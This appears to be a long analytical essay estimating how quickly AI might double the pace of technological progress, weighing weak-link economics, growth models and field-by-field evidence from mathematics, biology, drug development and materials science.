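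Growth in chip supply has slowed. The total computing power of new chips grew about sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT's release set off a rush to buy Nvidia's H100, and has grown 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation. Growth in spending is harder to sustain. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the five largest buyers of AI hardware were on course, by the third quarter of 2026, to be spending more on equipment than their businesses bring in.

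If total spending stopped growing, better chips would still multiply agent capacity by about 1.5 a year, and better software perhaps by three. Together they would roughly match the recent growth in agent capacity, so discoveries could still double within ten years. But software progress might slow too. Cunningham and colleagues point out that algorithms have improved while researchers had more and more computing to test them on, and nobody knows how fast they would improve without that growth. If cheaper chips were the only source of growth, the central estimate would be a doubling of discoveries in 22 years.

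## Allowing for the parts of research that AI does not speed up

The estimate that technology could double in seven to 11 years assumes that AI can do every part of research. AI agents cannot yet run a clinical trial or build a telescope by themselves, and people still choose most of the problems. Allowing for these slower parts adds only a year or two if researchers can make up for scarce experiments with more thinking. If they can't, the first doubling could take decades, unless laboratories grow quickly too.

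### How one slow step limits a project

Suppose a team is testing a new battery material. It spends 20 days deciding what to try, 30 days making and testing the material, 40 days analysing the data and 10 days checking the result. AI can do everything except the making and testing. If it does its 70 days of work ten times as fast, the project takes 37 days instead of 100. If it does that work instantly, the project still takes 30 days. The team can then finish about 3.3 projects in the time one used to take, and better AI will not raise that number.

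Economists call the experiment a weak link because the team cannot skip it and its slowness holds back the whole project. But the team can adapt by using AI to screen thousands of candidate materials and then making only the most promising ones, so that it learns more from each day in the laboratory.

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how far researchers can shift from one input to another. Suppose AI thinking becomes 10% cheaper relative to experiments. If researchers respond by using about 10% more thinking per experiment, σ is 1. If they use only about 5% more, σ is 0.5. A fixed supply of any one input caps total research when σ is below 1, but not when it is 1 or higher.

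The two cases below divide research into thinking (X) and physical inputs (P), such as equipment, materials and laboratory time. X and P both equal 1 today. In both cases, thinking makes up 70% of the cost of research, and AI can do all of it. The 70% is illustrative, and the true share varies widely between fields.

### If extra thinking can make up for scarce experiments

When σ is 1, total research effort is:

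S = X^0.7 × P^0.3

A ten-year doubling first needs a 9.8-fold jump in S. If physical inputs stay fixed, thinking has to rise by 9.8^(1/0.7), or about 26-fold. Each doubling of technology then needs 9.2 times as much research effort as the one before, which takes about 24 times as much thinking. By the end of the first decade, thinking has to reach about 620 times today's level. If today's ten million researchers do all of the present thinking, that is the work of about six billion people.

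This large increase in the requirement causes only a short delay because the supply of AI is growing so fast. If AI starts out doing the work of 200,000 researchers, it would double technology in about 13 years instead of 11 at 2.5-fold growth, and in 8.5 years instead of 7 at 4.6-fold growth.

To allow for physical experiments, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the required increase in thinking from 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. This matches the formula if thinking makes up 75% of research, since 10,000^0.75 is 1,000. They are in effect assuming that physical inputs slow research down but never cap it.

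### If every input is essential

When σ is 0.5, the formula becomes:

S = 1 ÷ (0.7 ÷ X + 0.3 ÷ P)

With P fixed at 1, the arithmetic is the same as for the battery project. Ten times as much thinking raises total effort 2.7-fold, a hundred times as much raises it just under 3.3-fold, and an unlimited amount raises it about 3.3-fold (1 ÷ 0.3).

With λ at 0.75, a 3.3-fold rise in effort increases the growth of technology from 1.25% to about 3.1% a year. Technology would double in about 22 years if growth stayed at that rate, but growth would slow as the easier discoveries ran out, because effort could no longer rise to compensate. Even with unlimited AI, the first doubling would therefore take about 58 years, slightly longer than at today's pace. Today's pace depends on research effort growing by 4% a year, whereas this case assumes that nobody ever adds another laboratory.

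With physical inputs fixed, AI would have to do about 90% of research to reach the 9.8-fold jump, and about 99% by the end of the decade. The next table gives the same figures for other values of σ, with an unlimited supply of AI.

| σ | Highest total effort if AI does 70% of research (today = 1) | Share AI must do for 9.8-fold effort | Share AI must do for 90-fold effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 99.5% | 99.997% |
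| 0.5 | 3.3 | 90% | 99% |
| 0.75 | 37 | 53% | 78% |
| 1 | No limit | Any share | Any share |

A modest change in σ therefore matters more than any plausible change in the number of AI agents. The growth of physical inputs matters just as much. The table below shows how long the first doubling takes if AI starts out doing the work of 200,000 researchers.

| Assumptions | AI effort grows 2.5-fold a year | AI effort grows 4.6-fold a year |
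|---|---|---|
| AI does all research | 11 years | 7 years |
| σ = 1, AI does 70%, physical inputs fixed | 13 years | 8.5 years |
| σ = 0.5, AI does 70%, physical inputs fixed | 61 years | 60 years |
| σ = 0.5, AI does 70%, physical inputs grow 4% a year | 35 years | 34 years |
| σ = 0.5, AI does 90%, physical inputs grow 4% a year | 22 years | 21 years |
| σ = 0.5, AI does 70%, physical inputs grow 25% a year | 15 years | 14.5 years |

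When σ is 0.5, faster growth in AI saves at most a year. Once AI has done all the thinking that laboratories can use, only more laboratories, or better use of them, can speed up research.

### Getting more out of laboratories

MacAskill and Moorhouse think physical experiments will be less of an obstacle than the second case implies. AI could design more informative experiments, replace some with simulations, and run others with robots.

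Suppose better design makes each experiment twice as informative, and simulation replaces half of the physical work. As a rough estimate, the formula with σ at 0.5 then gives a ceiling of about 13 times today's effort, up from 3.3, which is enough for the initial jump. Both improvements look plausible in fields where scientists already have good simulations. But a simulation's accuracy depends on the measurements used to build it, so simulation will help least in poorly understood fields.

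These are also one-time gains. To keep technology doubling, effort has to keep rising by 25% a year, and if AI has already done all the useful thinking, physical inputs have to rise at that rate. Robots could supply some of this growth because they can work around the clock and factories can make more of them. They can run more experiments at once, but they can't shorten a growing season or the wait to see whether a patient's cancer returns.

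If AI effort grows 4.6-fold a year and σ is 0.5, a doubling within ten years requires physical inputs to grow by about 50% a year, or nearly 60-fold over the decade. If physical inputs make up 30% of the trillion dollars that the United States spends on research, they cost about $300 billion a year today. Sixty times that would be more than half of what the US economy now produces, so robots would have to make experiments far cheaper as well as more numerous.

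### What past automation suggests

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to measure weak links, and it covers the whole economy. It models production as a long list of tasks, all of them essential. People or machines can do each task, and companies use whichever is cheaper. Automation occurs when machines improve enough to take over a task from people.

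They set σ at 0.3. One review of the many estimates of how easily machinery can replace labour found an average of 0.3, and two more recent studies found values between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat such figures as upper limits on σ, because the estimates include cases where machines take over whole tasks.

Spending on computers also suggests that σ is below 1. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If businesses could easily substitute computing for other inputs, they would have bought so much more of it that its share of income rose.

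This evidence makes the first case, with σ at 1, look optimistic. But the evidence concerns the production of ordinary goods and services. Research could be more flexible, since a laboratory can often answer the same question with a different experiment.

Jones and Tonetti also needed to know how many tasks machines had taken over since 1950, which no official statistics record. For each industry, they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research, which searches for sources and writes a report on them, to list at least 100 essential tasks that people could do in principle. They then asked it how far machines had taken over each task at intervals of about a decade, and averaged the answers. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

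In the model, replacing a person with a machine brings no gain at first, because companies switch when both cost the same. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep getting better at the task, while people hardly improve. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines' productivity at their tasks rose at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's.

They then calculate what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. At least 87% of TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared, because the two thirds of the work that machines did not do would have held back production.

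The 87% figure depends heavily on the inputs. It falls to 57% if σ is 0.1. If σ is 0.5, it rises to 134%, which means that TFP would have fallen. If machines took over tasks at half the rate that ChatGPT reported, their estimated advantage over people almost vanishes, and Jones and Tonetti give no figure for the lost growth. They call their use of ChatGPT a "heroic measurement", and in the January draft they described it as the key weak link in their results. The 87% is best read as illustrating how weak links work, because it is too sensitive to its inputs to settle how much growth came from automation.

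### Two futures for growth

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti let automation speed up research as well as production. More output pays for more research, which improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks. Assuming no duplication between researchers, they set the strength of the fishing-out effect at 3, close to Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the US economy. In their model, unlike in the two cases above, the automated share of work can rise over time.

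In the slow scenario, machines keep improving at the average rate for American business since 1950. Growth in income per person rises from 2.0% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. By 2060 people are 13% richer than they would have been without any acceleration.

In the fast future, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, where their advantage over people has grown by 9.5 percentage points a year. Income per person grows by 4.2% a year in 2020, when the simulation starts, 6.1% in 2030 and 9.6% in 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The infinite value should not be taken literally, but it shows that the feedback eventually overwhelms the weak links in this version of the model.

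In the fast future, income growth passes 7% around 2033. Technology is still growing too slowly then to double in ten years, because part of the income growth comes from adding machinery. By a rough calculation from the model's investment rate, TFP growth reaches the required 6.9% around 2040. That date is probably too early, since the simulation has growth at more than twice its old rate in 2020, which did not happen. If the same acceleration had started in 2026, income growth would pass 7% in about 2039 and technology would reach the required pace in the mid-2040s.

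The results also differ between versions. In the January draft, people in the slow future were 19% richer by 2060, not 13%. In a May 2026 talk, Jones showed newer simulations in which growth in the fast future starts at 4.7% and rises to 7.3% and then 13%. If those figures are for 2020, 2030 and 2040, as in the March version, growth passes 7% just before 2030. The revisions have not changed the general result that weak links delay an acceleration by decades but do not necessarily prevent it.

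*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), an essay with the same title as the talk, gives an example from research. Computers can invert a matrix, a standard step in data analysis, almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Jones argues that growth will accelerate only when machines can do the vast majority of such tasks. If so, the weak links in research include judgement as well as laboratory work, and AI does less than the 70% of the work it does in the two cases above.

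In the talk, Jones said he expected AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He compared AI with self-driving cars, which took more than 20 years to get from a desert race in 2005 to their present limited use.

### Whether the past is a good guide to AI

Jones and Tonetti's slow future assumes that automation will continue much as it has since 1950. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) points out that almost nothing in the model is specific to AI, and that an economist could have written most of it ten years ago. He was responding to the January draft, but his objections apply equally to the later version.

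One of them is that companies will aim research at whatever is holding them back. In the model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task in a fixed pattern, so nobody can choose to work on the weak links first. This omission matters because improving a weak link helps most. But companies have had the same incentive since 1950, and the measured rate of automation already reflects their efforts. AI would add to this effect only if it made it easier to direct research at weak links, which it may well do.

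Coey also proposes treating AI agents as a growing population of digital workers. In the model, the human workforce grows by 1% a year, and its slow improvement holds the economy back. The number of digital workers could multiply several times in a year, but they would help only with tasks they can do. Even ten billion agents would not remove the weak link in a biology laboratory if they could not do physical tasks such as pipetting.

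Some people expect AI to raise research productivity by improving itself. The model cannot represent this because it does not separate ideas about AI from other ideas. Coey adds that AI might weaken the fishing-out effect by helping scientists find and combine earlier work. Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the feedback between ideas and automation in one number, which must exceed 1 for growth to explode. It is 0.95 in the slow future and 2.06 in the fast one. By their formula, even a small reduction in the fishing-out effect, from 3 to 2.8, would push the slow future past 1. The explosion would still be very far off, so this matters more for the next century than for the next decade.

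Coey's last point applies particularly well to research. In the model, either a person or a machine does each task, and a machine never makes a person better at a human task. But scientists mostly use AI as an aid. If AI helps a biologist choose between hypotheses, it speeds up a human task, and the weak link is less weak than the model assumes. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

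A simpler reason to doubt the slow future is that Jones and Tonetti's data end in 2023 at the latest, and in 2017 for several industries, so they cover machines that each did one job. A robot that welds cars cannot learn to paint them, so automation had to proceed task by task. AI that can learn almost any job might take over many tasks at about the same time, including manual ones if robots become equally flexible. Once machines did every essential task, some other scarce input, such as energy, would limit growth instead of the slow improvement of human labour.

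Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for at least several decades. Their examples include comforting a patient with dementia through a confused night, running a kindergarten class and rewiring a renovated building. The first two need not prevent a doubling of technology, since neither is a step in research. The third is more relevant, because somebody has to build, wire and repair the laboratories.

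### An earlier and much lower forecast

In 2024, before any of this work, the economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known forecast of small effects. He estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the following decade. Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of the data behind that estimate and arrived at 0.7 points. Adding Acemoglu's figure to the 1.25% baseline would shorten the doubling time of technology from 55 years to a little over 51. Adding Aghion and Bunel's would shorten it to about 36.

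Acemoglu estimated how much AI would save on existing work. He explicitly left out the chance that it would change the process of science, because he did not expect large effects of that kind within ten years. People often cite his forecast against claims about faster discovery, although it provides evidence about AI in offices and very little about AI in laboratories. It also predates AI agents that could carry out long projects on their own.

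### The disagreement that matters most

The two sides disagree partly about σ, but much more about how quickly machines will take over the tasks that people still do. In 2023 people did about 19% of the tasks on Jones and Tonetti's list. At the past rate of 1.7% of the remainder each year, that share would take about 41 years to halve and more than 130 years to fall to 2%. If AI took over 20% of the remainder each year, the share would fall to 2% in about 11 years. Weak links are just as binding in both cases, but they last a century longer at the past rate.

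AI agents' success on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects has risen steeply, which favours the faster rate for work on a computer. Much of that work had been hard to automate for decades. It would be odd to assume that AI will need another 40 years to automate half of what is left.

But that test includes no manual work, and robots need motors, hands and sensors, which can't be copied like software. Until machines can build and run laboratories with little human help, the σ of 0.5 and the slower rows of the table deserve more weight than the seven-year estimate. A doubling in about 15 years is then possible if governments and companies expand laboratories by around 25% a year, six times as fast as research effort has been growing.

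## Making the estimate field by field

The estimate of about 15 years treats research as one activity that is 30% physical, but few fields are close to that average. Mathematicians need no laboratory, while chemists spend around 40% of their research time on work they have to do by hand.

The average physical share is misleading because a field's share strongly affects how far AI can speed it up. Suppose half of all research has no physical part and the other half is 60% physical. If σ is 0.5 and nobody adds a laboratory, unlimited AI could raise research effort without limit in the first half but only 1.7-fold in the second. A calculation using the average share, which is again 30%, would give a 3.3-fold increase for research as a whole.

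Fields also start from different rates of progress, as the figures for chips and crops show. To compare them fairly, we can ask four questions about each: what counts as progress, which step is slowest, what AI has changed, and whether a ten-year doubling is plausible.

### Mathematics

Mathematicians make progress by proving theorems and by finding ideas that explain them or raise new questions. Proofs are unusually easy to check because a computer can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. People only have to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem they meant to prove. AI agents can therefore make thousands of attempts and discard the failures without waiting for a referee or an experiment.

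On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). That is 880,000 hours of work, or more than 400 years for one full-time employee.

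In November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that the same breakdown can happen with no outside force. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up its method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, appeared the same month. The hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859.

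These results show what AI can do, but they are a poor measure of how fast mathematics is advancing. Mathematicians solved one of the seven Clay problems in the first 25 years after the institute chose them in 2000. AI then helped to solve two in three months. That rate is 200 times faster and would finish the list within a year, but it's more likely that AI became good enough to solve several old problems at about the same time. Famous problems also attract far more effort than ordinary ones, and companies rarely announce the problems their agents failed to solve.

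Another difficulty is that nobody knows in advance how much effort a mathematical idea will take to find. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, von Hippel (2026) says this is why he tested AI on a long calculation instead. A former physicist, he challenged AI companies to work out how particles scatter in a simplified theory, to a precision that physicists call nine loops. Anthropic's Claude did it within about a month. Each extra loop makes the calculation harder, so physicists could judge its difficulty beforehand.

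Mathematicians could measure the rate better by drawing a random sample from a long list of problems, such as the thousand or so that Paul Erdős posed. They would record how many of the sampled problems AI solved each year and what all the attempts cost, including the failed ones. Experts would still have to judge how much the solutions mattered.

As proofs become easier to produce, choosing questions is becoming the slowest step. In *Claude-shaped science*, Schwartz (2026) describes building a toolkit for exact calculations around problems that suit Claude. Claude found uses for the calculations in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. At first these connections were often correct but scientifically unremarkable, so Schwartz had to work with specialists to find questions that mattered in each field.

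The number of theorems proved each year could easily double within ten years, probably much sooner. Mathematical understanding may grow more slowly, because people still have to absorb the proofs and decide what to ask next.

### Biology

Biologists want to understand living things well enough to predict and change what they do. The slowest step in this work is usually an experiment on something alive. Cells take days to grow, and researchers using a mouse model of an age-related disease have to wait until the mice are old to get results.

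AI's biggest success in biology so far is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein structure predictor. *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, by the biologist Blekhman, reports that Demis Hassabis, who shared a Nobel prize for AlphaFold, called it "a billion years of PhD time done in one year". That figure follows if each of 200 million predicted structures would have taken a doctoral student five years. But nobody would have paid students to work out most of those structures, so the figure is a poor measure of how far biology advanced.

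A better test is whether biologists did anything new with the predictions. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) reports Hill and Stein's (2026) finding that, after the release of AlphaFold2, basic research increased on proteins with no previously known structure, relative to proteins that already had one. The comparison is useful because the second group had less to gain from a prediction, while both groups experienced the same general changes in biology.

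The result also eases a common worry that researchers will crowd into data-rich topics because AI works best there (the "streetlight effect"). AlphaFold seems to have drawn biologists towards less familiar proteins. However, a relative increase does not prove that they made more discoveries in total, since some may have switched from one protein to another.

AI agents can now search biological data on a scale no human team could match. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that scientists adapted for editing genes. The search of DNA databases took 21 hours, but two weeks later nobody knew what the system did, according to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). A researcher formerly at the University of Copenhagen said the finding was essentially the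 same as his team's unpublished work.

MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026) reports that some observers also object to treating AI as the discoverer, arguing that new knowledge comes from many people working together with a growing set of tools. These systems' unknown function matters more for estimating the rate of discovery than who gets credit for finding them. If AI finds a thousand such systems and laboratories can study only ten a year, biology will advance at roughly the pace of the laboratories. In *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), surveyed scientists already reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

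Anthropic has argued that agents may matter more in the routine work between discoveries, according to Fortune (2026), which covered its partnerships with the Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. Focusing on routine work is sensible because it takes up much of a biologist's week. But biological knowledge still looks unlikely to double in ten years unless laboratories also grow or become far more automated.

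### Fifty years of biology in five

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is much more optimistic. In a forecast Blekhman quotes, he expects AI to let biologists make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. That is about ten times the normal pace, or nearly twice the speed-up needed to double technology in ten years.

Blekhman objects that AI mostly speeds up reading, data analysis and coming up with hypotheses, which rarely hold a project back. A successful grant application takes 12 to 18 months from submission to award. Recruiting patients for a study can take years, and breeding mice with the right genes takes many months. Ethics committees, contracts between universities and peer review add further delays. If reading and hypotheses take 5% of a project's timeline, making them 100 times faster shortens the project by less than 5%.

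The arithmetic is right for the length of a single project, but the rate of discovery also depends on how many projects are under way. If every project takes five years, a laboratory can still double its output by running twice as many at once. Waiting for mice to age accounts for much of a project's length but takes little of a biologist's working time, so AI that frees researchers' time could let them run more projects at once. The extra projects would need more money, mice and laboratory space, though.

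The delays matter most when each project depends on the results of the last. A line of research with ten five-year steps takes 50 years however many teams work on it. To fit it into five years, biologists would have to shorten the steps or skip some, perhaps by using AI to predict the results. Blekhman's argument is therefore stronger against Amodei's forecast than against a modest increase in the number of discoveries.

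Blekhman's own best example suggests that some delays can shrink a great deal. Capable, a San Francisco start-up, announced in 2026 that it could go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of its platform's six modules designs drugs. The company saved most of the time by building its own animal facility, getting its protocols approved in advance and keeping veterinarians on standby. Blekhman is right that AI did not produce this speed-up. But AI gives companies a reason to pay for faster laboratories, because a good design is worth more when they can test it the next day.

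Many of the other delays come from rules and habits that could be changed. Blekhman suggests funding proposals within four weeks and reviewing papers within two. Such reforms would help scientists even without AI, but universities and funders have had good reasons to make them for decades and mostly haven't. A tenfold speed-up across biology within ten years seems unlikely because it would need these reforms, much larger laboratories and better AI at about the same time. Such a speed-up is easier to imagine in genetics, where much of the evidence is already in databases, than in the study of ageing.

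### Drugs

For drugs, progress means longer or healthier lives. The number of approvals per year is a rough substitute, but much quicker to measure. The slowest step is testing in people. *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020*, a 2021 report by the trade group BIO and two analytics firms, found that drugs took an average of 10.5 years to go from the first human trial to approval, and that only 7.9% of the drugs that entered human trials were approved.

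Because of these delays, even an excellent drug that AI designed today would not reach patients until around 2037 if trials started tomorrow and ran at the usual pace. Most of the drugs that regulators will approve before then are already in trials or about to enter them.

AI could still raise the number of approvals by choosing better drugs to test. Phase II, the middle stage of trials, is where companies first find out whether most drugs work, and only 29% pass it. If that share doubled and nothing else changed, approvals would double too. Amodei also argues in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that trials are slow partly because many drugs barely work. A more effective drug does allow a smaller trial, since one with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many patients to prove that it works. But doctors would still have to follow those patients for long enough to see the benefit and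 notice any harm.

So far, AI seems to have helped more with making safe molecules than with picking ones that work. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) counted 21 successes among 24 AI-discovered drugs that had completed Phase I, which mainly tests safety. In Phase II, 4 of 10 succeeded, slightly better than the industry average, but ten drugs are too few to tell whether the difference is real.

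Two examples show how far such drugs had come by the end of 2025:

- Rentosertib treats a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose its biological target and to design the molecule. In a 12-week trial of 71 patients, the lung capacity of those on the highest dose rose by 98 millilitres on average, while it fell by 20 in the placebo group. The drug still needed larger trials.
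- Zasocitinib treats psoriasis. Takeda reported in December 2025 that it had succeeded in two Phase III trials, the last stage before approval. Its designers relied heavily on simulations of physics as well as machine learning, so it is an AI-designed drug only in a loose sense.

Bazzichi and colleagues cite studies which found that AI speeds up drug discovery most for drugs of medium novelty and at firms with enough expertise to spot false positives. This suggests that AI will help less with entirely new kinds of treatment, which often produce the largest medical advances.

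Competition could push research the same way. In Bazzichi and colleagues' model, AI makes it easier to combine distant ideas, so companies at first aim for more radical inventions. But AI also helps their rivals, and once it does enough of the research, new products replace old ones so quickly that risky projects no longer pay. Companies then turn to safer improvements. Drug patents weaken this effect, but a rival can still overtake a patented drug with a different molecule. Drug approvals might then double while the average new drug did less good.

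The number of drugs approved each year could double by 2036 if AI greatly improves the odds of success in Phase II trials. The 5.5-fold speed-up needed for technology to double in ten years is not plausible for medicine in the first decade, because clinical trials alone take that long.

### Materials

AI can now propose new materials far faster than anyone can make them. Progress in this field means better materials, such as batteries, magnets and alloys, but the best-known results count predicted compounds. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023), Merchant and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported 2.2 million new crystal structures and picked out about 380,000 as the most stable. Other researchers had independently made 736 of the predicted structures.

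The 736 are good evidence that many of the predictions are right, but they don't give a success rate, because nobody had tried to make most of the others. Even a stable crystal may not be useful. A new battery material has to hold enough charge, last for thousands of cycles, and be cheap to produce by the tonne. Companies often need a decade or more to get a material from the laboratory into products, so making and testing materials is the slowest step.

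Robots can take over part of this work. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski and colleagues, 2023) reported that a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Palgrave and colleagues, 2024) re-examined the data and argued that the software had often misread the measurements and that the laboratory had made no new materials. The robots mixed and heated the powders without trouble, but the system was poor at identifying what they had made, which better AI might well improve.

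By 2026 even well-funded laboratories were only partly automated. Capable, the company that tests drug designs within a day, was still hiring engineers to connect its robotic arms and liquid handlers. But materials scientists, unlike drug developers, do not need human volunteers, and many of their tests take hours, so adding robots could speed up the whole process. A doubling in ten years is more plausible in materials science than in medicine, at least for properties that a machine can measure quickly. Durability will take longer to establish, because people have to be sure an alloy or a solar panel will last for decades.

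### Anthropic's scenarios

The most detailed attempt to compare fields is Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), by the economists Johannes Hermle, Benjamin Jones, Lukas Althoff and colleagues. It covers about 207,000 research sessions with Claude and Claude Code, the company's coding agent. It also surveys 528 researchers and models how much AI could raise research output. Anthropic sells Claude and Claude Code, so it has an interest in the answer.

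The study used an AI model to read each session and assign it to a task in SciNet, a list of 7,262 research tasks in 34 fields. Park (2026), in *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서*, a Korean summary, reports that on 5,000 artificial sessions with known answers, the model chose the right field 83% of the time and the right task 69% of the time. The results for fields are therefore more reliable than those for tasks.

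AI use varied widely between fields. Computer scientists are 4.3% of the world's researchers but accounted for 32.7% of the Claude Code sessions. Researchers also used AI least for coming up with ideas, which they ranked as their most important work in the survey. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that it made up only 4.2% of Claude sessions and 2.1% of Claude Code sessions. Some of that work may have happened in sessions that the model labelled as something else.

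新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告：全球科研产出或拉爆16倍* (2026), a Chinese article, explains the costs that the scenarios start from. An hour of a researcher's time costs $95, and an hour of an agent's costs $30. The agent needs 0.2 hours to replace one hour of human work, so work that used to cost $95 now costs $6, about a sixteenth as much. The research budget stays the same, and researchers spend the savings on more research.

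In the first scenario, everyone uses present AI as fully as possible. It takes over between 27% and 52% of research hours, depending on the field, with a median of 38%. At 52%, a project costs roughly half as much as before, so the same budget pays for about twice as many. Of the other two scenarios, one assumes that AI does 75% of the non-physical work, and the other assumes that it does all of it.

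| Field | Present AI, fully used | AI does 75% of non-physical work | AI does all non-physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 2.02 times the output | About 7 times | 15 to 16 times |
| Computer science | 1.96 times | About 8 times | 15 to 16 times |
| Chemistry | 1.41 times | 2 to 3 times | 3 to 4 times |

Physical work explains most of the gap in the last column. It takes up 38% to 41% of research hours in chemistry, materials science, biomedicine and agriculture, but about 4% in most other fields. The weak-link formula from the last section gives a similar result for a field that is 40% physical, about a 3.3-fold increase, if σ is 0.5 and laboratories can spend their savings on more physical work.

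In the first column, output in the arts rises only 1.35-fold with present AI, less than in chemistry, although the arts involve little laboratory work. The arts gain less because developers train AI by letting it practise on tasks a computer can score, and an interpretation of a painting is hard to score. In the last column, the arts catch up with statistics only because that scenario assumes AI can do everything that is not physical.

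The limit of 16 comes from the price of AI, so halving the price would double the limit. Prices for a fixed level of ability have been falling much faster than that, though the best models may stay expensive. At $30 an hour, for example, the agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem would have cost about $26 million.

The economists present these figures as scenarios, not forecasts. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), the model does not fully account for equipment and materials or for the quality of the hypotheses, and the first omission probably makes the laboratory figures too high. The model also covers only research time. SciNet estimates that researchers spend 63% of their working hours on teaching, reviewing and other duties. If AI took over some of those duties, researchers would have more time for research than the scenarios assume.

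### From more research to faster progress

Sixteen times as much research output does not mean that technology improves 16 times as fast. If we treat output as research effort and use the main values of λ and β, we can work out the effect of a single permanent increase on top of the usual 4% annual growth in effort. Suppose each field's figure applied to the whole economy:

| Increase in research effort | Years for technology to double |
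|---|---|
| None | 55 |
| 1.4-fold (chemistry, present AI) | 49 |
| 2-fold (statistics, present AI) | 42 |
| 3.5-fold (laboratory fields, all non-physical work automated) | 33 |
| 16-fold (other fields, all non-physical work automated) | 14 |
| 32-fold (the same, with AI at half the price) | 9 |

Even if every researcher used present AI fully, technology would therefore take far longer than ten years to double. Full automation with somewhat cheaper AI would be enough for a ten-year doubling in fields without laboratories. Cheaper AI helps much less in laboratory fields. Even if AI were free, research effort there would rise only about sixfold under the same assumptions, and technology would take about 24 years to double. Amodei's tenfold speed-up of biology would first need effort to rise more than 20-fold, so it depends on robots doing much of the physical work.

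In the survey, about 40% of researchers expected AI to be able to carry out whole research projects by 2030, and 64% expected this by 2035, while 16% thought it never would. Most of the respondents worked in the life and health sciences and already used AI, so they are not typical of scientists in general.

An experiment in social science, a field that involves little physical work, suggests that even the first scenario will take time. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a trial in which 400 randomly chosen researchers got free access to Claude Code for two months. Six months after the trial began, they had started 14% more projects than a control group but had not submitted or posted more papers.

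This is a weaker test of the scenarios than it looks, because many people in the control group used AI anyway. For data analysis, 42% of the researchers with free access used it, compared with 35% of the control group. The trial therefore measured the effect of a small difference in use, whereas the scenarios assume that everyone changes how they work. Six months is also a short time to finish a paper.

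### Combining the fields

To get from fields to the whole economy, we weight each field by how much of the economy uses its results. Roughly, we multiply the growth of each industry's technology by that industry's share of output, then add the results to get the growth of the overall technology level. Mathematics has almost no output of its own, so new theorems add to this total only through the software, machines or drugs they improve.

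If AI did all the non-physical work in the research that the whole economy depends on, effort in research that needs no laboratory would rise 16-fold, and technology there would grow by 10% a year at first. Effort in research that needs laboratories would rise 3.5-fold, and technology there would grow by 3.2%. If each kind of research served half the economy, overall growth would start at 6.6% a year, just short of the 6.9% needed to double in ten years. If research without laboratories served only a quarter, growth would start at 4.9%. The second case seems closer to the truth, because most of what people buy is physical or depends on physical things, such as food, housing, transport and medical care. In both cases growth would then slow as easier discoveries ran out, unless effort kept rising.

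The weights also change over time. When an industry becomes much more productive, its products get cheaper, and people usually do not buy enough extra to make up for the lower price. The industry then takes a smaller share of their spending, so its further progress adds less to the total. This happened in farming, which once employed most people and is now about 1% of the US economy. More recently, the share of American business income that goes to computers has also fallen.

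An example with two equal industries shows how strong the effect can be. Technology grows by 12.5% a year in the fast one and 1.25% in the slow one, for an average of 6.9%. The table uses a σ of 0.5, where σ now measures how easily buyers switch between the two industries' products.

| Years from now | Fast industry's share of spending | Overall technology level (now = 1) | Level if the shares had stayed equal |
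|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 36% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 25% | 2.9 | 4.0 |
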